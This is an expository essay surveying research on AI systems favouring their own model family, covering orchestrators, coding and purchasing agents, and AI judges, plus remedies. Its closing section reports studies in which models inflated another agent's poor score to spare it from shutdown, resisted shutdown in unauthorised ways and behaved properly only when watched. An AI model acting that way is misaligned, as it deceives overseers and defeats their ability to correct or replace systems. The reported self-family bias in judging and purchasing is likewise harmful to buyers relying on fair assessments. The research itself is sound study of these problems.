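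None of these studies tests whether an orchestrator with a free choice shows an own-family preference, meaning that it favours models from its own developer or lineage more than their quality warrants. Gao and colleagues had nearly everything needed for such a test. Eight of their ten orchestrators had a relative in the pool, and Claude Haiku 4.5 could even choose itself. The other two, Kimi and DeepSeek, had no relative and could have served as the comparison group. But the paper reports scores, costs and speed, and does not count which helpers each orchestrator picked.

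Suppose such a count showed that Kimi and DeepSeek gave 20% of subtasks to Claude Haiku, and Claude Sonnet gave it 35%. The extra 15 points might come from Sonnet favoring its own model family, or they might be justified because Sonnet writes instructions that suit Haiku particularly well. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing how well Haiku did under each orchestrator, and by repeating the test with the models' names removed. Evidence about AI judges would not settle the question, because a judge scores work it can read, while an orchestrator chooses a helper before there is any work to read.

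### Thirteen runs against three

A model that delegates often can get most of the runs even if it has no preference for its own family. Suppose users like models A and B equally and send each 1,000 requests. For each request, model A starts three subagents, and each of those starts three more. Model B starts one subagent, which starts one more. Every subagent uses the same model as its parent, and each agent counts as one run.

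- A generates 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 runs per request
- B generates 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 runs per request

A gets 13 of the 16 runs, or 81%. Without delegation, each model would have had 50%, so delegation gives A a fitness in runs of about 1.6 for the period and B about 0.4. B would match A in runs only if 81% of users preferred B. With a third level, A would make 40 runs per request and B 4, and A's share would be 91%.

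This depends on subagents inheriting the model of the agent that starts them. If A's subagents ran on a cheaper model from another lineage, C, then C would get 12 of every 16 runs and A would get one. A's share of runs would fall to 6%, below B's 19%, even though A behaved exactly as before.

The measured differences between models are also smaller than those in the example. Smyth and colleagues do not give an average number of subagents, but if it was four whenever a model delegated, GLM-5.3 would make 1 + 0.74 × 4 = 3.96 runs per request and Fable 5 would make 2.76. With equal numbers of requests, GLM-5.3 would get 59% of the runs.

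Counting runs can also exaggerate the gain in computing. If thirteen agents divide up a job that one agent could have done, each does less, and A's share of computing stays closer to half. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, agents that had to delegate read 87% of the distinct lines in the files, compared with 67% for those working alone. That is about 30% more, though it counts each line once even if several subagents read it. Some extra runs may be wasted. Gao and colleagues found that weaker orchestrators often repeated work without getting better results, and this repetition still raises a model's run count.

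A has gained 13,000 runs but no successor, because running a model doesn't reproduce it. Whether the runs make a successor more likely depends first on how customers pay. If they pay by the amount of text processed, A's developer earns more. If they pay a flat subscription, the extra runs cost the developer money, so it has a reason to discourage them.

A subagent's run could shape the next model more directly through its records. Lan and colleagues trained on records from subagents as well as orchestrators, provided the final answer was correct. But they discarded many very short subagent records, so a model that produces thirteen records per request does not contribute thirteen times as much to its successor.

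A spending cap limits A's advantage only if it applies in the right place. The table assumes that every run costs the same.

| Limit | Runs by A | Runs by B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, per request | 13 | 3 | 81% |
| Ten subagents per request, as the insurer's engineer allowed | 11 | 3 | 79% |
| Enough money for five runs per request | 5 | 3 | 63% |
| Enough money for three runs per request | 3 | 3 | 50% |
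| One budget of 8,000 runs, shared by both models | 6,500 | 1,500 | 81% |
| Separate budgets of 3,000 runs for each model | 3,000 | 3,000 | 50% |

A shared budget halves total runs and leaves A's share unchanged. If requests alternate between the two models, the money runs out after 500 each, leaving 500 of each model's requests unanswered. Separate budgets equalise the runs, but A then completes only about 230 requests while B completes all 1,000. Users would notice that and would probably stop being indifferent. Claude Code's defaults, as Kelly reports them, match the first row until somebody sets a budget.

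## AI agents that buy or recommend AI products

The insurer's router and orchestrator could only choose among models the company already paid for. The IT manager had approved those models, possibly after asking a chatbot which vendors to consider. An AI system's choice can lead to a purchase in at least four ways, and the person who signs for the purchase sees less in some of them than in others.

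### Four routes to a purchase

| Route | What the AI system does | Who signs | What that person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A chatbot names one or more vendors | The manager who takes out the subscription | The names and some reasons, but not the vendors it left out |
| Code | A coding agent writes calls to one company's model into a program | The engineer who accepts the code | A working program, with the vendor's name in a few lines out of hundreds |
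| Bids | A purchasing agent scores offers and draws up a shortlist | The procurement officer | The ranking and a summary of the best offers |
| Online market | An agent picks a service and pays for it | Nobody signs for the single purchase, though somebody set a budget | A line on a statement afterwards |

A manager who asks a chatbot for advice knows that the choice of vendor is open and can look up others, but an engineer who tells a coding agent to add a feature that summarises claims may never think about vendors. The website Amplifying gave Anthropic's Claude Code 2,430 open-ended prompts that named no tools. It points out that the agent installs packages, sets up the connections and commits the code, so the tool it picks is the one that ends up in the released product.

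Researchers have tested the first two routes directly. For bids and online markets, the closest evidence comes from experiments in which models choose between written descriptions of goods.

### The vendors that models name

In the most direct test of AI advice on AI products, *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about brands in 42 categories, from running shoes to AI assistants. Each model had to name a brand, choose one and recommend one, answering with a single name each time. In a separate test, Parikh asked for a recommendation and then "Which one would you pick?"

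When asked about AI assistants, the models most often named Siri, recommended ChatGPT and made Claude their final pick. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, and other developers' models did so in 15%. If Claude's quality alone explained the 92%, the other models should have recommended it far more often, unless they knew much less about it. Parikh concludes that developers' models favour their own assistants, but gives figures only for Anthropic's. Parikh also discloses that Claude helped run the tests and draft the paper.

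The preference did not extend to the developers' other products. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and the Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did. The preference therefore seems specific to the model itself, and a general bias toward the company's products is an unlikely explanation.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025), suggests how this could work. Models had to match good and bad words to one of two AI names. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o gave the good words to GPT and the bad ones to its rival at least 90% of the time. Through the developer interface, the same model split the words almost evenly. This is probably because only the website version starts with a hidden instruction telling the model that it is ChatGPT.

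Lehr and colleagues then added one line to the instructions. When they told GPT-4o its true identity in that line, the preference returned. When they told it that it was Gemini or Claude, it preferred that rival instead.

They also asked for ratings of AI products. In one scenario, a software executive wanted an opinion on a security tool, and the descriptions differed only in the model that powered it. Under its true name, GPT-4o rated the GPT version 5.74 out of 7 and the Gemini version 5.62. Under the name Gemini, it rated them 5.60 and 5.88. Another scenario concerned a medical chatbot for a hospital.

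GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash significantly favoured the product that matched their assigned identity in 12 of the 16 tests on AI products. GPT-4o did so in all eight of its tests, and Gemini in only four of its eight, all when it was assigned a rival's identity. Under its own identity, Gemini never rated the Gemini product significantly higher. Instructing the models to be neutral and unbiased changed little.

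The gaps in the ratings are small but large enough to reverse the order of two close bids. Both models are now old, so the exact sizes probably matter less than the finding that an identity line can shift the ratings. A company that builds a purchasing agent writes that line itself. In the word test, models given the name of an invented model, Kingo, preferred Kingo, so a neutral made-up name might weaken an agent's bias towards its real developer.

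### Code that commits its owner to a vendor

A coding agent can act on its own advice, whereas a chatbot leaves that to the buyer. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf et al., 2026) tested models on 20 programming tasks that each required an outside service, such as data storage, translation or a hosted language model. Amazon, Google and other companies offered comparable services for every task.

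Counting how often Google's models chose Google would not reveal a bias, because any model might choose Google for its popularity. Catal and colleagues therefore used three models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, whose developers owned none of the competing services, as a baseline:

bias = share of the model's code that uses its own provider − share of the baseline models' code that uses that provider

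Six of the ten models with an affiliation showed a significant bias when they wrote a single piece of code. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest, at 18.8 percentage points, followed by Amazon's Nova Pro with 12.2 and GPT-5.4 Mini with 7.9. Catal and colleagues counted OpenAI's models as affiliated with Microsoft's cloud. The bias was larger when the models worked as agents and wrote a ten-file program, reaching 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.8 for Nova Pro and 18.2 for GPT-5.4 Mini. All seven affiliated models that ran as agents leaned towards their own provider.

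Showing the models a list of alternatives did not reliably reduce their bias. When the models acted as agents and the prompt included documentation for several providers, Nova Pro's bias fell from 51.0 points to 10.6, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 13.1 to 19.6.

An early choice also affected later ones. Four of the ten files did jobs unrelated to the main one. In a program for sending messages between systems, for example, they summarised text, checked it for unsafe content, translated it and stored records. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file in 75.6% of its runs, and in those runs it also chose Google for 90.3% of the unrelated files. An agent can therefore choose a language model for summarising because it has already picked the same company's messaging service.

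This persistence is weaker evidence of own-family preference than the comparison with the baseline models, because a human engineer might also stay with one company to have one account and one bill. The averages also cover all 20 tasks, only three of which concern language models, text embeddings or platforms for running models. Catal and colleagues claim only to have found a pattern in the code, and warn against inferring intent from it.

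*The Invisible Hand* (2025), the first study in this line of research, measured concentration with an index that runs from 0, when providers have equal shares, to 1, when one provider has everything. In speech recognition, the index averaged 0.91 across seven models, which suggests that selectors from different lineages share a preference.

### When the selector sees only a description

An agent that compares bids or listings may see little more than the text each seller supplies. In *AI AI Bias*, a preprint later expanded for the journal PNAS, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters who wrote that text.

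One study used 109 products from a shopping website, each with a human-written description. GPT-4 extracted the facts from each description into a plain list, and a model wrote a new description from the list. Another model then saw both versions and had to recommend one, once in each order. Because both texts described the same product, a consistent preference could only come from how they presented it.

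In the preprint, eight models chose between descriptions written by humans and ones written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Seven picked GPT-4's version 83% to 95% of the time, and the smallest, with four billion parameters, did so 53% of the time. Laurito and colleagues suspected that sales talk might explain the preference, so they also tried a prompt that did not ask for an attractive description, and the results were similar.

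The journal version, *AI–AI bias* (2025), added film summaries and used five models as both writers and selectors: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. Laurito and colleagues also gave the texts by the two GPT models to human raters, who did not know which texts a machine had written.

| Items | Writer of the machine text | AI selectors that chose it | Human raters who chose it |
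|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

If the machine-written descriptions were simply better, people should have liked them as much as the models did. For products, the gap between the models' and people's preferences is too large for better quality to explain, unless models spot signs of quality that people miss. But the human data come from only 13 research assistants, about six for each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call them preliminary. The gap is modest for abstracts, and there is none for the film summaries written by GPT-3.5.

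These results could arise because all the models prefer the same kind of prose, or because each prefers its own. A shared preference would benefit the lineage of the model whose prose is most preferred, whichever model is choosing, whereas a preference for its own prose would lead each model to favour its own lineage.

A table with writers in the rows and selectors in the columns can separate the two. In this invented example, each cell gives the share of cases in which the selector chose the machine text over the human text.

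| Writer | Selector A | Selector B | Selector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 75% |
| B | 65% | 80% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 55% | 55% |

Selector B shares most of selector A's apparent preference for A's own text. A picks its own text 90% of the time and C's only 50% of the time, but B also picks A's text 85% of the time.

The three diagonal cells, where a model judges its own text, average 75%, and the other six average 65%. Each model appears once as writer and once as selector on the diagonal, and twice in each role off it, so popular writers and generous selectors raise both averages equally. The 10-point difference is the average advantage selectors give their own text.

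Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, did this with the real tables, which he rebuilt from 21,828 recorded choices. His model for each cell is

share = overall average + writer effect + selector effect + γ (only if writer and selector are the same model) + noise

and γ is the premium. On products the diagonal averaged 78.8% and the other cells 77.5%, so γ was 1.3 points. On abstracts it was −1.0 and on films 5.4. Over all three it was 1.9, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

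To see whether chance could produce these numbers, Żatuchin recalculated γ for all 120 possible arrangements of the selectors' labels. For the three tables together, 17 arrangements gave a premium at least as large as the real one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only pair from the same developer, showed no sign of favouring each other's text either.

The test would almost certainly have detected a premium of 5 points but could easily miss one of 2 or 3. It covers five models from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. He worked from public records, so others can check his numbers.

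Parikh found a large own-family preference and Żatuchin found none, but the two results are compatible. Parikh's models answered with brand names, whereas the selectors in the PNAS study saw unsigned prose. This suggests that a purchasing agent is more likely to favour its own developer when the bids name the developer. A buyer could test for this by hiding the names and ranking the bids again.

Hiding names would not remove AI agents' shared preference for certain models' writing. Sellers who know about this preference have a reason to use the most preferred model to write their listings. Every selector in the PNAS study chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, so GPT-4 could be run more often this way even if no AI agent ever recommended it as a product.

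Parikh also found that in 26 of the 42 categories, the models' most common final pick differed from the brand they named most often, and the models tended to agree on which brand to pick instead. For example, they named Nike most often but usually picked Brooks, and named Google most often but usually picked DuckDuckGo. In three families of open models, Parikh traced the shift to a training stage called direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one of them marked as better. That stage raised the probability of the specialist brand over the well-known one by 11 to 24 percentage points, although the training pairs contained almost no brands.

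In one of the three families, GPT-4o had marked the better answers, and the stage moved the model's picks about 8 points (interval 2 to 14) towards the brands that GPT-4o itself recommends. A judge's preferences may therefore pass to models of another lineage through examples that never mention what those models come to prefer.

### What an AI buyer prefers by default

A company rarely tells its purchasing agent how much risk to accept or how much to value a famous brand, so the agent uses its own defaults. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) estimated the risk aversion of 12 models by having them choose between pairs of investments, such as one that returns 5% on average with small swings and another that returns 12% with swings twice as large. All 12 were averse to risk, by amounts that varied between developers.

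An agent that applied this to suppliers might prefer an established AI vendor to a newcomer whose product is better on average but less predictable. This is conjecture, since the experiment involved only portfolios. Moving an option to another place on the list, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. This altered choices only when they were already close, as choices between bids often are. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned an open model to a chosen level of risk aversion, so a company can train an agent to the level it wants.

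*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes experiments in which three commercial models recommended only well-known brands when the products looked identical. This advantage disappeared when the descriptions contained any sign of quality. Claims of expert endorsement could also overcome it, and had the same effect as raising a product's actual rating by 0.17 points. When every brand made such claims, the brands gained almost nothing, but a brand that made none while its rivals did got no recommendations.

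Models also often recommend AI as a field. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) gave 11 models 100 open-ended requests for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists of five suggestions, usually in first place. This could be good advice, so they also compared the models' estimates with official records.

The models estimated salaries for 495 pairs of real jobs, one in AI and one not, under each title with every other detail unchanged. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.17%. The AI jobs actually paid 2.66% more, so the models exaggerated a real difference. All 11 models also overestimated AI salaries by more than comparable non-AI salaries.

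Such a bias could lead an AI adviser to recommend an AI product where ordinary software or another employee would do. This would enlarge the market for every lineage without changing any lineage's share, so fitness would stay the same. A lineage would gain share only if the additional customers chose differently from existing ones, for example by taking whichever vendor their coding agent uses by default.

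### From a purchase to a successor

A purchase can help fund the developer's later models. Suppose the insurer pays a developer $200,000 a year, and serving the insurer costs $120,000. If the developer spends half of the remaining $80,000 on training, the contract adds $40,000 to the budget for the next model. The contract adds nothing to that budget if the developer sells at a loss or pays out the profit.

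A manager can cancel a subscription within a month, but a company whose software calls a particular model keeps paying for it until somebody rewrites the code. When the model's developer retires it, the easiest replacement is usually its successor, which needs few code changes. A coding agent's choice of model can therefore bring that developer revenue over several model generations.

In *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a March 2026 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that buyers' choices shape AI models. If he prefers OpenAI's models to DeepSeek's, OpenAI earns more and makes more of what sells, and his choice may sway other buyers and help finance the infrastructure around the model. A satisfied customer also buys the next generation, so a model in effect reproduces by pleasing people. Buyers mostly reward usefulness, though Cowen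 grants that they also reward flattery.

Cowen contrasts this with choosing a mate. Some women may prefer "cads", men who sleep around and make bad partners. The preference can survive because their sons may sleep around too and spread the genes for it. Cowen sees nothing comparable in the market for AI, and considers the pressure there fairly benign. His one major worry is military buyers, who prize obedience, and he thinks the danger in that case comes from the people giving the orders.

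The contrast with cads depends on the buyer being a person. A harmful preference can spread in this way only if it is inherited together with the thing preferred. Cowen's liking for a chatbot does not become part of the chatbot's successor. But if a purchasing agent runs on a model that favours its developer, each purchase from that developer helps fund a successor that may have the same preference. The preference then helps cause its own spread, even if the company that pays would have done better buying elsewhere.

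A simple calculation illustrates how much purchasing agents' bias towards their own developer could shift market share. Developers X and Y sell equally good models, and at first each supplies half of all purchasing agents. Agents built on X buy from X 70% of the time, while agents built on Y buy equally from both. X's share of sales is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 60%. If each developer's share of sales becomes its share of the next generation of agents, X's share of sales rises to 62%, then 62.4%, and levels off at 62.5% because Y's agents keep buying from both developers. If Y's agents favoured Y just as strongly, sales would stay evenly split.

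The loop also continues only if successors keep the preference, which developers can train away or strengthen. Cowen's argument is strongest where buyers can see quality. An agent that compares prices and test results may buy more carefully than a busy manager, and *Incumbent Advantage* suggests that such evidence quickly outweighs a famous name. If the claims program keeps failing, somebody at the company will also look for another vendor.

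Cowen trusts the market because a model has to please the person who pays for it. This argument is weaker where buyers cannot easily see quality, because there the AI buyer's taste decides who gets the revenue. In the PNAS study, the AI selectors chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time, and the human raters chose them 36% of the time. A seller competing for orders from AI agents has reason to follow the agents' taste, even though most of the human raters preferred the other text.

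## AI judges: whether they favour their own family or spare other systems

The AI judge in the insurer's case gave the claims program eight points out of ten. Unlike a router or an orchestrator, a judge reads the finished work, so its choices should be better informed. But the judge is also a language model, and it may come from the same developer as the model it is grading.

### How a judge scores and where the scores go

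A judge's prompt contains the task, one or more answers, and usually a scoring guide. The judge scores a single answer, picks the better of two, or ranks a longer list. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the judge pairs of answers and told it to reply with only A or B. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, so they could compare the probabilities of A and B. They then swapped the order of the answers, asked again and averaged the results.

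Swapping the order of the answers matters because many judges favour whichever comes first. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families of open models compare pairs of answers in both orders. The judges picked the first answer 78% of the time, and in 55% of pairs their verdict changed with the order. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict in half the pairs, so a higher rate means that position influences the verdict. Averaging the two orders turns each pair with a changed verdict into a tie, which cancels the effect of position but also discards any real preference the judge had between those answers.

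Leaderboards, which buyers read, rank models by the scores. A router can learn from the scores, as RouteLLM's did. Developers use them to select training data or as rewards in training, which is how the insurer's eight points influenced the next model. A company can also use them to decide whether to keep an AI system in service.

In some fields, one developer's models do much of the judging. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found OpenAI's models were the most common judges in tests of medical AI. If those judges favour their own family, many medical benchmarks will be biased towards OpenAI's models.

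### When a judge is right to prefer its own answers

Ansari and colleagues gave 620 questions from practising American doctors to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst. The answers came in random order without the models' names.

Counting how often a judge picks its own answer exaggerates the bias of strong models and can hide the bias of weak ones. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other seven judges also ranked its answers second on average. Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answer above only 18.8% of the competing ones, which was still higher than the other judges placed it.

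A judge may also prefer its own answer because it uses the same beliefs to write and to mark. Suppose a model believes that five days of an antibiotic are enough for some infection, while the other models believe that seven are needed. It will write "five" and mark "five" as correct. If five days are enough, it deserves the high mark and the other judges are mistaken. If not, it has failed to catch its own error, as people often do when checking their own work. In both cases the judge helps models that share its beliefs, without showing favouritism.

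### Separating bias from quality

Researchers need some estimate of how good an answer is before they can call a judge's mark too high. Chen and colleagues used three other models as reference judges: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They defined the bias as

bias = share of comparisons the judge awards to its own answers − share the reference judges award to the same answers

In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B each judged their own answers against the other's. The reference judges awarded Qwen 54.5% of the wins, while Qwen awarded itself 52.3% and Llama awarded Qwen 50.0%. Relative to the reference judges, Qwen undervalued its own answers by about two points and Llama overvalued its own by four and a half. Without the reference judges, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself slightly.

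The reference judges are also AI systems, so Chen and colleagues checked them against people on 100 pairs of answers from a large and a small Llama model. People preferred the large model's answer 63% of the time, and the reference judges did 66% of the time. The two groups agreed on 74 of the pairs, so the reference judges are better at estimating averages than at judging single pairs.

With this method, an incompetent judge can look biased. Chen and colleagues report a bias of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version, both against Llama 3.1 70B. A judge that could not tell good answers from bad would award itself about half the wins. If its answers deserved only 8%, the formula would give a bias of 42 points even if the judge had no preference for its own text. This may explain part of the large biases reported for small judges.

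Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people as the reference and separated the influences with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. In simplified form, their model is

judge's score = strictness + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if a related model wrote it) + error

The strictness term allows for judges that mark everyone high or low. β measures how closely the judge follows human opinion, γ is the own-model bias, and λ is the family bias. In an illustration by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If the judge's own answer and another model's answer both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

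They estimated these terms from nine models' answers to 596 prompts, with three trained people marking each answer. The marks were noisy. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but largely because most marks were similar. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, averaged only 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

This noise can distort γ. When human scores measure quality imperfectly, the regression cannot remove all the real differences between models, and it can attribute the remainder to self-preference. It would then overstate self-preference in strong models and understate it in weak ones.

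### A panel in which every family judges every other

Awuni and colleagues avoided the need for a perfect measure of quality by comparing judges on the same answers. The four model families were Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families, which gave 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 answer orders × 4 judge families). No judge marked its own answers, so any bias towards its family would favour a related model's text.

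A family's support under a given judge is the share of its comparisons that it wins, with ties counted as half. To look for bias, Awuni and colleagues compared the support that a family gets from its own judge with the support it gets from the other three judges. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would mix bias with quality, because a judge should support a strong family more.

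| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three judges | Same-family lift | Its judge's average support for the other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | 48.6% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | 50.1% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | 46.0% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | 48.6% |

The Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased towards their own families, each scoring its family 7.6 points higher than the other judges did. Their own scores alone make Qwen's judge look much more biased, because it gave its family 16 points more than it gave the others, while Yi's judge gave its own slightly less. That difference arose because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's the weakest.

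Two people who did not know which models had written the answers also compared 400 pairs of answers and agreed on 266. When Awuni and colleagues added these verdicts to their analysis, the same-family effect did not shrink, going from 0.370 to 0.382 on the statistical scale they used. The two people often disagreed, so the check could still have missed small differences in quality.

### The size and direction of the bias

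Ansari and colleagues also held the answer fixed and changed the judge. Their main measure is

rank bias = average place from the seven other judges − place from the model's own judge

so a positive number means that a model puts itself closer to first than the others do. They calculated a similar bias in marks, on a scale from 0 to 5. The places in the table follow from the published win rates. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, placed itself above 89.5% of its seven rivals, which gives an average place of 1 + 7 × 0.105, or about 1.7.

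| Judge | Average place from the other judges | Average place from itself | Rank bias | Bias in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
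| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap varied widely and was largest for the two OpenAI models. Sol ranked its own answers near the top, while the other judges ranked them in the middle of the field. Opus's gap was moderate partly because the other judges already ranked it second on average, so it could gain at most one place, and it gained nearly that much.

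Poor judgment could explain the Qwen results. An indecisive judge tends to place every answer nearer the middle of the list, and both Qwen models moved their low-ranked answers toward the middle. Poor judgment cannot explain Sol's result, because Sol moved its answers from just below the middle almost to the top.

Gains in rank can be converted to percentage points for comparison with the other studies. In a list of eight, moving up one place means beating one more of seven rivals, so 1.22 places equal about 17 percentage points in head-to-head wins, and Sol's 2.94 places equal 42. Awuni and colleagues found smaller same-family lifts, of 3.4 to 8.4 points. The difference may come from the newer models, the medical questions, or letting judges rank their own text.

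Żatuchin, by contrast, found a premium of only about two points when older models chose between unsigned descriptions and summaries, and his estimate ruled out a premium as large as 17 points. Doctors' questions need longer answers that involve more decisions, such as which risks to mention and which evidence to cite. That may give a judge more to recognise as good by its own standards, but nobody has tested this explanation.

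Bias depends on the task, even with the same eight models. When Ansari and colleagues had them talk to a simulated patient and then rank one another's conversations, the average bias was only 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on conversation length. Sol's bias averaged 0.89. A single figure for a judge's bias will therefore mislead people who use that judge for a different task.

Some judges mark their own answers down. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers three-quarters of a point less than the other judges gave them, yet it ranked them above 94% of the competition. Terra is probably a strict marker in general, which would lower its marks without changing its ranking. Llama 3 8B is a better example of a judge biased against its own answers, because Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that it marked them down even after they had allowed for its strictness and for what people thought of the answers.

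In the same study, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves, while Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bias. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their relatives. Noise in the human scores could explain part of this pattern, since those two are strong models and Llama 3 8B is a weak one. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, also a weaker model, favoured itself.

Even the smaller biases can matter on a leaderboard. Awuni and colleagues compared their average same-family lift, 6.7 points, with the gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that uses an AI judge. The lift was larger than eight of the nine gaps, and the median gap was 1.09 points. They did not recalculate the leaderboard with other judges, so the comparison shows only that a judge's family could plausibly decide the order of close competitors.

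### Familiar wording

The judges in these panels did not see who wrote each answer, so something in the text must cause the preference. The leading explanation is that judges give higher scores to wording that is familiar to them. Researchers can measure familiarity directly by giving a judge an answer and recording the probability it assigns to each token.

Awuni and colleagues measured the probability that judges gave to the first 400 characters of every answer. On average, a judge gave each token of a related model's answer about twice the probability it gave a token from an unrelated model. When they added this difference to their statistical model, the same-family effect fell by 61%. Between equally good answers, the original effect would raise the related model's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%, and the remaining effect would raise it to about 53%.

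They warn against reading the 61% as the share that familiarity causes. A developer that trains its models to cite sources, for example, will get models that often write citations and judges that value them. Citations will then be both familiar to the judge and good by its standards, and a probability cannot show whether familiarity or quality raised the mark. A cruder measure, the overall similarity of two texts' style and meaning, did not predict the judges' choices.

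Chen and colleagues tested the effect of style more directly. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous, and asked the judges to choose again. Among the base versions of Llama 3.1, the attractive style cut the bias from 18.7 points to 7.2 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 3.3 to 1.4 in the 70-billion-parameter model. They checked that the rewriting left the meaning almost unchanged, so more than half of the bias in these two models seems to depend on style.

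If familiarity is the cause, a judge can favour related models without recognising them, because successors and fine-tuned versions tend to inherit their ancestor's phrasing and the judge rewards it. A rival trained on the judge's output might also benefit, so a developer could raise its model's scores by imitating a widely used judge. This is an inference, since neither study tested a model trained on its judge's output.

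### What remedies achieve

Hiding the models' names did not reduce the bias when models judged answers. Ansari and colleagues compared rankings with and without names on 200 of the medical questions, and the bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Names probably matter more when a model has little else to go by, as in Parikh's test of brand recommendations.

Removing the scoring criteria barely changed the bias either; it was 1.26 places without them, on a sample of 100 questions. Ansari and colleagues also cite a study by Pombal and colleagues in which the preference persisted under yes-or-no criteria meant to be fully objective.

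Using a larger judge does not reliably reduce bias. Chen and colleagues found much less bias in large models than in small ones and recommend using large ones, but in the medical study the more capable model was the more biased one in three of the four families. Reasoning models can be biased too, and one that Chen and colleagues tested gave itself 4.8 points too many.

Rewriting answers in a common style works better, but the rewriting model replaces the original phrasing with its own, which could favour models from its own family, and it removes differences in clarity that a customer may care about. Chen and colleagues also reduced the bias of two different models by training both on the same data. This may give the two models the same preferences, where before each favoured its own family.

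Developers can use the regression of Spiliopoulou and colleagues to estimate the bias and subtract it, which works as long as the bias stays the same. Sol's bias fell from 2.94 places on single answers to 0.89 in conversations, so if Ansari and colleagues had calculated a correction from the single answers, it would have badly over-corrected the conversations.

Mixed panels are the most practical remedy. If eight judges from four families each rank the answers, a model's own vote counts for only an eighth of the result. Sol's average rank was 1.7 when it judged itself, 4.7 from the other seven judges and 4.3 from all eight. Leaving a model's relatives out of the panel would remove their influence. Awuni and colleagues found that the make-up of the panel changed 18.5% of the pairwise results, compared with a panel balanced between families.

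A panel of AI judges cannot correct a preference that all its members share. In the medical study, an answer twice as long as another ranked 1.31 places better on average, even after allowing for its source. Longer answers may be more complete, but Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long medical answers kept their high scores when the experimenters paired them with unrelated questions. The comparison with outside judges would not reveal this preference because the outside judges share it. Only human judgments could, and doctors had not finished reviewing the medical answers when the study appeared.

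### When a low score means replacement

Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that companies are starting to have AI agents supervise and assess other agents. A poor assessment may lead the company to shut down the agent that was assessed.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested eight models in invented scenarios. In one, an agent had to mark poor work by another agent it had worked with before, and an honest mark would have led to the other agent's shutdown. Models raised the score so that the other agent would pass, though nobody had asked them to protect it. Models also resisted the shutdown in other unauthorised ways, and some behaved properly only when they believed that people were watching.

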